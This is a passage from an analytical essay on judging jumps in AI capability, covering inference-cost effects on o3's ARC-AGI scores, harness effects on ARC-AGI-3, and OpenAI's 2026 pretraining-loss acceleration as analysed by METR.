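orders of magnitude unexplained. If efficiency normally doubles each year, the 2026 model was about 9 times as efficient as expected. If it normally improves fiftyfold, the figure is about 1,100. Faster normal progress makes the surprise larger, because more of the old 10 points a year must have come from algorithms and each tenfold increase in hardware must have been worth less.

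Even the rate of efficiency improvement depends on which older method is the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers with one added refinement. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over plain Transformers stays at a factor of two. Nobody can check a claim about efficiency gains unless it names the reference method.

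Researchers can also train models with old and new methods under the same conditions and measure directly how much compute the new ones save, as Gundlach and colleagues did. This approach is sound but expensive, so researchers have used it only with small models.

Researchers can also fit the curve to one period and test it on the next. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this with thousands of open-weight models in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed. Then they counted what share of models from the following period exceeded it. If 10% did, rather than the expected 2%, compute alone would no longer explain what models could achieve.

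On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models above the old line stayed within 2 percentage points of the expected share. On hard mathematics problems, later models beat the line more often than expected. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated ceiling rose from 3% to 94% on these problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest data. The mathematics results are strong evidence that something besides size improved mathematical ability. However, Zhang and colleagues compared periods only where their ranges of compute overlapped, so the test provides little evidence about a frontier model that uses more compute than any before it.

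### When developers do not publish their compute

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute "given both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Outsiders could see how accurate OpenAI's predictions were on a graph that set GPT-4's compute to 1, but they could not place the model on a curve with other companies' models. For several large closed models, including GPT-4.5, Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates of model size and training data. Their main conclusions held without those models, but the accuracy of any single residual depends on the accuracy of the estimate used to calculate it.

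In the worked example, an error of half an order of magnitude in the compute estimate can change the conclusion. If the 2026 model really used 31,600 units of compute instead of 10,000, it was exactly on trend. If it used 3,160, the trend line predicts 135, and the residual doubles to 10 points.

Reasoning models make this comparison harder because developers publish little about their post-training compute, and the models also use extra compute at run time. Mertens and colleagues left ten reasoning models out of their main analysis because they lacked run-time data. Epoch AI notes a year in which capabilities improved although training compute grew little. A curve based on training compute alone would show large residuals for such a year, but it could not separate the effects of better data, better algorithms and longer reasoning.

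### Sudden increases in spending

A model can perform exactly as its training compute predicts and still arrive far earlier than people expected. The effect on a worker whose job it can do, or a government that has to regulate it, is much the same whether the developer found a better algorithm or bought a hundred times as much computing power. On this view, a sudden gain in capability counts as a jump just as much when the compute-scaled trend explains it.

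The objection is right about the time people have to prepare. In the worked example, the 2026 model was 1.5 years ahead of the trend over time. Compute had been rising tenfold a year and then rose a hundredfold in a single year, which put it one year ahead of its own trend. If compute drove all the earlier progress, the faster increase in compute explains one year of the model's lead, and the 5-point residual explains the other half year.

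Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That sum covers all the company's compute, so it does not show that any one training run grew threefold. The increase is also not clearly a break from the earlier trend, since OpenAI's data centre capacity had grown about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025.

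A jump that comes from a burst of spending is more likely to be a level jump than a slope change. At 2026 prices, a company that spends $50 billion a year on computing would have to spend $5 trillion a year to get a hundred times as much, so no company could repeat such an increase often unless computing became far cheaper.

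## OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI and the cost of running a model

A trained model often scores higher when testers let it use more inference compute, the compute it uses to answer questions. Neither a chart of scores by date nor a curve fitted to training compute shows how much testers spent on inference. This spending became hard to ignore in December 2024, when a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 set a record on ARC-AGI at a cost of up to thousands of dollars per puzzle.

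ARC-AGI consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the puzzles to be easy for people and unlike anything a model could have memorised. Language models made little progress for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, scored 5% in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the tests. ARC Prize called the o3 preview's result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities".

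At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran the preview with two budgets, on 100 unpublished tasks and 400 public ones:

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Score | Tokens used | Cost per task at $80 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 unpublished | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $27 |
| 100 unpublished | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $22 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $1,900 |

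The score of 75.7% met ARC Prize's cost limit of $10,000 and took first place on its public leaderboard. The score of 87.5% required about 172 times as much compute, which gives an exchange rate between compute and points:

(87.5 − 75.7) ÷ log₁₀ 172 = 11.8 ÷ 2.24 = 5.3 points per tenfold increase.

On the public tasks, the larger run used 86 times as many tokens and scored 8.7 points higher, or 4.5 points per tenfold increase in tokens. Both rates are rough. The 11.8-point difference comes from only 100 tasks, so its standard error is up to about 5 points.

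OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training tasks. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it could not tell how much the training contributed.

### Three prices for the same run

OpenAI had not set a price for o3 when ARC Prize tested it, so ARC Prize estimated the cost from the prices of other models. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) highlights the first estimate of $6,677 for six attempts at each of the 400 public tasks. That is $60 per million tokens. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, an expensive version of OpenAI's previous reasoning model, and every estimate rose tenfold. *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the estimate for the larger run rose from about $3,000 to about $30,000 a task. In December 2025 ARC Prize adopted the price of o3-pro,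 $80 per million tokens, which lowered most of the estimates.

Old estimates still appear elsewhere. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives $200 and $20,000 a task for the two runs. At $200 a task, the 100 unpublished tasks would have cost $20,000, twice the limit the run was supposed to have met. ARC Prize's table still gives $167 for the public tasks with six attempts, apparently because nobody updated that row. At $80 per million tokens, the figure should be about $22.

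None of these corrections changed the number of tokens or the exchange rate above. Token counts are therefore the better measure for comparing two runs of the same model. They are less useful for comparing different models, because a large model uses more compute per token than a small one.

### How extra inference compute raises a score

A model can use more inference compute by reasoning for longer before it answers, or by attempting the same problem many times and choosing among the answers. The preview used about 56,000 tokens per attempt on the unpublished tasks at both compute budgets, so the extra compute went into more attempts.

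Repeated attempts can turn a very weak ability into what looks like a strong one. Suppose that each attempt independently has a chance p of being right, and that some check can recognise a right answer. The chance of solving the problem in k attempts is then

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, at least one of six attempts will succeed about 6% of the time, and at least one of 1,024 will almost always succeed. More attempts don't help if the chance is zero. The gain is also smaller without a reliable way to check answers. A tester who picks the most common answer will keep picking a wrong one if the model makes the same mistake often enough.

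On a chart of scores by date, the preview's two results fall on the same day, and a frontier series keeps only the higher one. The chart would look the same whether the model scored 87.5% with six attempts or with 1,024. A chart of score against cost per task shows the two results as separate points, with a shallow line between them. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* uses this kind of chart and connects each model's results at different levels of reasoning. The lines typically level off as reasoning time increases. If a new model's line lies above the old ones, the model scores higher for the same money, but if it only continues an old line to the right, the higher score comes from spending more per task.

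The difference matters in the worked example, where the 2026 model scored 145. Suppose it used a hundred times as much inference compute as the earlier models, and each tenfold increase added 5 points. With the earlier models' inference budget, it would have scored 135. That is half a year ahead of the prior rate instead of a year and a half, and 5 points below the compute-scaled trend's prediction of 140 instead of 5 points above it.

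### The o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and it scored well below the preview version. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it solved 41% of the unpublished tasks at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks, too few for a fair score. The tasks it answered first tended to be easier, so its 82% accuracy on those 37 is weak evidence of how it would do on the rest.

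OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model from the preview. It could process images, had further training for chat and other products, and had less inference compute available. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI, though its training data probably included some of the public puzzles. With so many changes, nobody can say how much of the 23-point drop from 75.7% to 53% was due to the reduction in compute.

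In a later comparison by ARC Prize, the released o3 scored 60.8% at the high setting and cost $0.50 a task. o3-pro scored slightly lower, at 59.3%, and cost about eight times as much, at $4.16 a task.

The released model also shows that the preview needed so much compute per added point only because it was on the flat part of the curve, where extra compute raises the score slowly. Going from low to medium reasoning raised the released o3's score by 12 points. ARC Prize gives the costs of those two settings only for ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, where the medium setting cost about twice as much. If the ratio was similar on the original puzzles, the released model gained 12 points with about twice the compute, whereas the preview used 172 times the compute to gain its last 11.8 points.

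### Whether earlier models could have bought the score

ARC Prize thought that o3 had an ability which earlier models lacked. It wrote that "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results" and attributed the improvement to a new kind of model that searches through possible chains of reasoning, though it could only speculate about how o3 worked. Alternatively, OpenAI may have spent more on computation to get a score that older models could also have reached with enough attempts. Testing older models with large sampling budgets could distinguish the two explanations. As the budget grows, their scores should level off far below 75.7% if o3's ability was new, but keep rising towards that figure if o3's score came from extra spending.

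Both sides are more confident than the published evidence warrants. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* claims that more compute could not have brought earlier models to o3's level, but supports this with the slow rise in scores from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. That rise came from changing the model, so it does not show what GPT-4o could have scored with a thousand attempts.

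Other systems had already scored far above 5%. OpenAI's o1, its first reasoning model, reached 32% at most. The researcher Jeremy Berman combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary language model, with a program that generated candidate solutions, ran them as code and used them to produce new ones. His system scored 53%, the best result before o3. Years earlier, trying large numbers of short programs without a language model had solved up to half the puzzles. ARC Prize also mentions a large ensemble of competition programs that were cheap to run and reached 81%, though on a different set of private tasks and with methods built for these puzzles.

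The size of the jump therefore depends heavily on which earlier model is used for comparison. Language models took four years to reach GPT-4o's 5%, a rate of 1.25 points a year. At that rate, AI Impacts' formula puts the preview's 75.7% about 56 years ahead of trend. With o1's 32% as the last earlier score, the lead shrinks to about six years. The 56-year figure mostly reflects how slowly language models had improved on the test without extended reasoning.

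Berman's result shows that search around an older kind of model could raise scores a lot, but it still fell 23 points short of the preview's cheaper run. It is also not a clean test, because it used a different company's model and the report gives no sampling budget. A comparison with o1-pro isn't clean either, because the two models used very different numbers of tokens. According to The Decoder, o1-pro scored around 21% at about $11 a task. At o1-pro's price, the preview's cheaper run cost about $200 a task, so it used roughly 18 times as many tokens.

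The released o3 is better evidence that something in the models had improved. ARC Prize found that systems which produce a single chain of reasoning usually stopped improving at around 30%, and o3 scored 53% and later 60.8% without the preview's large budget or its direct training on the puzzles. The preview's higher score was 55.5 points above o1's. The released o3 achieved 28.8 points of that gain at half a dollar a task. The last 11.8 points came from using 172 times as much compute. The 14.9 points in between could be due to the larger budget, the training on public tasks or differences between the two models. On this rough division, about half the jump was a real improvement available at modest cost, and at least a fifth came from spending more on compute.

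### The falling cost of the same score

In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on the original ARC-AGI at $11.64 a task. ARC Prize, as quoted by Willison, compared this with the o3 preview's 88% at about $4,500 a task and calculated that efficiency had improved roughly 390 times in a year. A chart of the best scores by date would show a leap in December 2024, when that performance was still very expensive, and a gain of only about 3 points over the next year, when most of the progress was in cost.

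By the following summer, the same performance cost two cents a task. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that a Chinese model dated 31 July 2026 scored 89.0% at that cost. ARC Prize had once paid people about $5 for each puzzle.

The size of the fall in cost depends on which preview run is the starting point. Two cents is about 230,000 times less than the $4,560 for the run that scored 87.5%, but only about 1,300 times less than the $27 for the run that scored 75.7%. The larger figure overstates how fast models became cheaper in general, because it starts from a run in which OpenAI spent 172 times as much for about 12 more points. The puzzles had also been public for years, and developers may have trained on similar ones, in which case some of the fall is specific to this test.

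Competing models with equal scores can also differ in cost. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Anthropic's Fable on the ECI, but that OpenAI's new models reached any given score at a much lower price on most of the graphs OpenAI published. Mowshowitz warns that OpenAI selected those graphs to show this advantage.

### ARC-AGI-2 under a fixed budget

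ARC Prize introduced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with the same format but harder rules. The released o3 scored 2.9% at $2.52 a task. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking had reached 52.9% by December, up from 17.6% for GPT-5.1 Thinking about four weeks earlier. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1% in the meantime. A DeepSeek model from July 2026 scored 61.4% at four cents a task, about a sixtieth of what o3 cost.

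Scores from ARC Prize's annual competition are easier to compare because entrants have a spending limit. Their programs run offline, and ARC Prize gives the limit as $50 of computing for 120 tasks, or about $0.42 per task. The best entry of 2025 scored 24% at $0.20 per task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%.

In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) attributes such gains in one 2026 entry to many complementary choices rather than any single component. Frieder started with an open model of 176 billion parameters and compressed it to fit on four modest graphics processors. Several copies of the model wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another step revised their answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard within a twelve-hour limit.

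This is strong evidence of progress that did not come from using more inference compute. The 67-point gain between the two winners may still be due in large part to expensive training, because a company had already paid to train the open model and a limit on running costs does not remove that advantage.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around a model

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small games. A player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. To play, a model needs a harness, which is software that shows it each new screen, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember.

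In September 2026, the harness made a larger difference than the 172-fold increase in budget had for the o3 preview. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted harness uses features the developer built for its own model. For Astra, these features preserve the hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

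| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

Astra's best run with the adapted harness scored 37 points higher than its best run with the standard harness and cost 28% less. On games it solved with both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens with the adapted one, partly because it could reuse earlier work. Among the standard-harness runs, the one with the most reasoning effort cost the least. Cost can therefore depend on how well a model plays as well as on how much a tester chooses to spend. A model that fails to understand a game may keep playing badly and cost more as a result.

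ARC Prize again wrote of a "step-function change", but the size of the step depends on the harness. MindStudio, a software company, lists 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. These scores probably come from the standard harness, because ARC Prize only began to report both harnesses routinely with Astra. If so, Astra scored 32.5 points higher than Opus 5 on the same harness. Comparing Opus 5's 30.2% with Astra's 99.9% on the other harness more than doubles the apparent jump, to 69.7 points.

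The title of Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) goes too far. The adapted harness let Astra keep its own earlier reasoning but gave it no knowledge of the games. A person who forgot everything except a page of notes after each move would also play worse. But Constantin is right that the two scores cannot form one series. Running GPT-5.6 Sol with the same adapted harness would show how much of Astra's 99.9% score came from improvements in the model.

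OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted harness in November 2026 and 70.3% with the standard one. The adapted score had little room to rise, while the standard score rose by 7.6 points. The gap between harnesses was wider for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% with the adapted harness and 49.8% with the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness at 81.2%, so the choice of harness also determines which company appears to be ahead.

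### Reporting a score with its cost

Any score used to judge a jump should be reported with the inference budget, the setup and the result at a fixed cost. The budget includes the number of attempts, the number of tokens and the price assumed for them, because the price of the o3 preview changed twice while its token count stayed the same. The setup includes the harness, any tools and any training on the test's own tasks. The opening text of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* omits the harness when it reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

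The fixed-cost figure should be the best score at or below a chosen price, because Astra's most expensive runs were among its worst. With a limit of $1 a task on the original ARC-AGI, the o3 preview has no entry, the released o3 scores 60.8%, and DeepSeek's July 2026 model scores 89.0%. With a limit of $5,000 a task, the preview enters the series in December 2024 at 87.5%, and later models add only about 3 points.

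## The 2026 break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 base models, which are networks that have finished pretraining but had no further training. Since early that year, the loss had been falling about seven times as fast as before. Unlike a benchmark score, pretraining loss does not depend on how many attempts a model gets, how long it may reason or which harness connects it to the test. Two indices of what finished models can do show no break at that time, so whether OpenAI's progress in 2026 looks discontinuous depends on the measure.

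OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that the intelligence of AI models comes mainly from training them to predict a very large body of text, and that most other methods only harness it. He also wants AI companies to use loss in shared safety standards.

### What the loss measures

OpenAI calculated the loss on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, held out of the training data. A loss of L means the model gave the correct next token a typical probability of e^(−L). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of OpenAI's figures. The figure for an unreleased model comes from 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper article.

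| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| OpenAI's internal model | 0.732 | 48% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

These small per-token differences multiply over the length of a text. The internal model's loss is about 0.18 per token lower than GPT-4's, which makes it roughly 50 million times more likely to reproduce a 100-token passage exactly.

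However, a given drop in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in ability. The loss fell by only 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but GPT-4 did far better on the simulated bar exam. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, though they were released almost three years apart. Yet GPT-5.2 Pro solved most of the original ARC-AGI puzzles, while GPT-4o solved almost none. Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, which is a reason for caution about the last row of the table.

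In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) stresses that log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, not how well it performs tasks, though he is struck by how well it still tracks performance in practice. Log-perplexity also doesn't capture any gain from a model writing out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI notes that such reasoning does not lower the loss.

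### Two lines through 13 models

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR's analysis of these figures, fits two connected straight lines to the losses, leaving out the internal model. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of about four to ten times, according to the Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

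By AI Impacts' formula, this is a sizeable lead. Nine months on the steeper line lower the loss by 0.117, so by mid-November 2026 OpenAI's models were

0.117 ÷ 0.022 − 0.75 = 4.6 years

ahead of the earlier trend.

The steeper line is fitted to few models. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 all came out before the break, so at most nine of the 13 models came after it, and those all appeared within about nine months. Because the two lines have to meet, a single sudden drop in early 2026 followed by slow progress would also tend to appear as a slope.

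The slower line fits the years before 2026 poorly. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is about as large as the total fall of METR's line from 2022 to February 2026. After GPT-4, most of OpenAI's base models hardly improved. The rate of 0.022 a year therefore averages an early fall and a long plateau. Without GPT-3.5, the rate would probably be close to zero and the ratio between the two slopes would be enormous, so the two slopes are more informative than their ratio.

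GPT-4.5 is an exception to the plateau. It was larger than the models released around it, and in early 2025 it had about the same loss as GPT-5.5 had in 2026. In a frontier series, which tracks the lowest loss so far, the record would have dropped with GPT-4.5 and then stayed there for about a year. Part of the steep fall in METR's chart therefore only brought OpenAI's newer models back to the loss of GPT-4.5. The part that set new records began later and includes fewer models.

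### Possible causes of the fall

Five explanations could account for the break. They make different predictions about how the loss compares with training compute, and about what happens next:

| Explanation | Loss compared with training compute | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI increased training compute after a long delay | All models lie near one curve | The fall slows when compute returns to ordinary growth |
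| Two years of research reached one model | One drop below the old curve, in early 2026 | The distance below the old curve stays about the same |
| Algorithms began to improve faster | The distance below the old curve keeps growing | The fall stays steep even if compute grows at its usual rate |
| AI began to speed up the research | The distance grows as researchers use more AI | The fall stays steep or steepens, and companies with similar AI see one too |
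| The test data favour newer models | The drop is much smaller on text other than code | Loss on code keeps falling faster than loss on other text |

Several of these could be true at once. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) combines a delayed increase in compute with a backlog of research and calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a base model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw adds that people who follow the industry widely believe OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the previous two years. In this account, once OpenAI had solved its problems, it could apply the accumulated research and then train larger models on computing power it already had. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the base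 model behind GPT-6.2 Astra. By outside estimates, the largest training runs take three to four months, so there was time for one.

gw does not insist that this is what happened, but thinks METR was wrong to leave it out of its report. The objection is a good one. It explains the plateau and the date of the break with events that people had discussed before OpenAI published its chart, and it needs no new source of progress. Its weakness is that it predicts no particular size for the fall, so almost any steep curve would fit it.

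A rough calculation also suggests that the plateau is the stranger part of the record. Suppose the loss follows a power law with the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured in small models. METR's slower line then corresponds to effective compute growing by a factor of only 1.3 a year if none of the loss is irreducible, or 1.8 if 0.5 of it is. Epoch AI guessed that better algorithms alone increased effective compute by a factor of 10 a year. The exponent may well differ for large models and for code, but growth this slow would be surprising at a company expanding as fast as OpenAI. Perhaps OpenAI used its better algorithms to make base models smaller and cheaper rather than to lower their loss.

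If the plateau was a delay, AI Impacts' method would count a return to the earlier trend as a discontinuity of zero years. But only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come before the plateau, and two models are too few to establish that trend.

Faster algorithmic progress is harder to assess, because OpenAI's methods are secret. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and public training data of different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient in six years, or 1.9 times a year. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models. If data quality does matter for OpenAI's models, faster algorithmic progress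 could largely be a better choice of training text, and more or better code in that text would lower the loss on code in particular.

The best evidence for an effect of AI-assisted research comes from another company, Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that METR assessed the company and concluded that AI had probably caused most of the doubling in its rate of progress. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the doubling, according to a passage quoted in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026). Opinions inside Anthropic differed, and one researcher quoted by METR favoured a cause other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

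The timing at OpenAI makes AI assistance a less convincing explanation for the start of the drop in loss. dprkay guesses that better algorithms take three to six months longer to show up in pretraining than in post-training, since a company has to train a new base model first. If AI assistance had lowered the loss from February 2026, OpenAI's benchmark results should have started improving faster in the second half of 2025. The ECI shows no such acceleration. A recent entry on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of short posts by a pseudonymous blogger, finds that the ECI of OpenAI's best models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024 and has risen at a roughly constant rate since. AI may still have helped OpenAI keep the loss falling at the same pace later in 2026.

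### Whether the test data could produce the break

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact. He argues that developers have emphasised code more in recent models, so a test made of code exaggerates their general improvement. Patel and Han avoided this problem in their study by comparing models' benchmark results, because loss on a fixed text is not a fair comparison between models with different training data.

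Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, offers some evidence against Ord's concern. He measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, on web text and on a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, and his estimate of how loss relates to the ECI changed little whichever set he used. But Ivanov did not test OpenAI's models or look for a break in early 2026. OpenAI could test the concern directly by publishing the same 13 losses on ordinary prose.

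Mowshowitz also mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI's loss figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss per token of 1.01 (0.91 ÷ 0.9) instead of 0.91, because the same total loss is spread over fewer tokens. The change could have hidden progress in 2024 and made METR's earlier line too flat. It could not have caused the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

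OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. Every model predicts the same code, so unusual passages affect all the losses, and the small size matters less for the break. The more serious risk is that a small sample of one company's code doesn't represent anything else.

### The missing compute figures

Cotra and colleagues also discuss what other data would help to interpret the fall. The most useful would probably be the training compute of each base model, and Raschka would also like to see the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis. If GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 lay on one curve, more compute would be enough to explain the break. If the newer models lay below the curve, better methods or more suitable training data must have contributed, and losses on other kinds of text would help to distinguish the two.

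Later models will provide evidence even if OpenAI publishes nothing about compute. If the internal model's loss of 0.732 represents the state of OpenAI's work in November 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about February 2027 on METR's steeper line, or in the spring of 2028 at the earlier rate. Reaching 0.70 early would not show whether compute or algorithms were responsible, but a return to slow progress would favour the explanation that the break was a one-time release of delayed improvements.

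### Anthropic's loss curve

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer responded by publishing the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may come from the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling.

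This fits gw's account quite well. If the main cause had been a discovery or AI assistance that both companies shared, we would expect similar breaks at both. A company that had never stopped improving its base models would have no backlog to release, so its curve would bend less. But a backlog at OpenAI cannot explain why Anthropic also accelerated, even by a smaller amount.

The two companies used different test data, and METR warns against comparing the series directly. A 0.1 fall in loss on Anthropic's data may require more or less improvement than the same fall on OpenAI's code, because some texts are inherently harder to predict. The shapes of the curves are somewhat more comparable than their values, but even the ratio between an early and a late slope depends on how much of the loss is irreducible.

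### Why the capability indices show no matching break

METR expected a break in loss to show up in what the finished models can do, because a base model's loss is probably related to at least some aspects of intelligence. It found no break around February 2026 in the ECI or the METR Capability Index (MCI), which Kinniment and colleagues used in METR's fourth-quarter 2026 update on public models.

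The ECI accelerated at other times, which the entry on nostalgebraist's page gives as 2024 for OpenAI and late 2025 for Anthropic. At OpenAI, the two measures moved almost independently. The ECI began to rise faster while the loss was nearly flat, and it kept rising at the same rate when the loss began to fall steeply.

For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss, but their ECI scores are 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). The 22-point difference equals about a year and a half of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI found for reasoning models. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and so cannot affect the base model's loss. Kaplan says more generally that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on the ECI and almost no change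 in loss. Anyone who tracked only loss in 2024 and 2025 would have missed most of OpenAI's progress.

Ivanov measured how large this effect is among open-weight models. He predicted each model's ECI from its base model's loss and its release date, which together explained 90% of the variation. Among models with equal loss, the ECI rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half their progress (52%, 95% interval 35% to 75%) would have occurred without any fall in loss. Ivanov does not know whether the figure holds for closed models such as OpenAI's.

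*Possible explanation for trend break discrepancies*, a METR research note of 5 December 2026 by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offers a hypothesis to explain the mismatch. Techkoll reports that they think models differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, the text a model writes while working on a problem. Improving this skill can raise benchmark scores even when the base model barely changes. The balance between progress in this skill and progress in the base model has varied among OpenAI's models over time, and both the ECI and the MCI let models use output tokens flexibly. METR describes its notes as unfinished work that has had less review than its research reports.

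Some invented numbers show what the hypothesis requires. Suppose an index rises by 14 points a year, with 1 point from better base models and 13 from better use of output tokens. If base models then contribute seven times as much, the index rises by 20 points a year. After nine months it is only 4.5 points above its old path, which would be hard to see because Epoch AI's 90% interval for the next record on the ECI is 10 points wide. For the index to show no acceleration at all, the contribution from output tokens would also have to fall from 13 points a year to 7 at the same time. That would be a coincidence unless one change caused the other, for example because OpenAI moved researchers and computing power from post-training to pretraining.

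If base models contributed much more than 1 point a year before 2026, the absence of a break in the indices is harder to explain. If they contributed 5 points a year, for example, a sevenfold increase would add another 30, which would almost certainly have shown up in the indices. Evidence from GPT-4o and o3 suggests that the contribution was small, at least at OpenAI. The indices may also have too few difficult tasks to measure the newest models' gains in full.

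Researchers could test the hypothesis by giving OpenAI's older and newer models the same benchmark twice, once with only a few output tokens allowed per question and once with no limit. If METR's researchers are right, scores with few tokens should have started to rise faster in early 2026. The gain from removing the limit should have grown quickly in 2024 and 2025, when the loss was nearly flat, and more slowly after that.

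## Release dates and unreleased models

The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 both end with models that the public cannot use. A chart of released models leaves these out. It records a company's progress only when the company chooses to release a model, so it can't show whether a large gain between two releases took a week or a year.

In the worked example, the best public score rises from 120 at the start of 2025 to 145 at the start of 2026, which puts the new model 1.5 years ahead of the prior rate of 10 points a year. Suppose the developer had finished a model that scored 132 in mid-2025 and kept it for its own staff. With that model included, AI Impacts' formula gives two smaller jumps. The first is

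12 ÷ 10 − 0.5 = 0.7 years.

By mid-2025 the index has gained 32 points in 2.5 years, so the prior rate for the second jump is 12.8 points a year:

13 ÷ 12.8 − 0.5 = 0.5 years.

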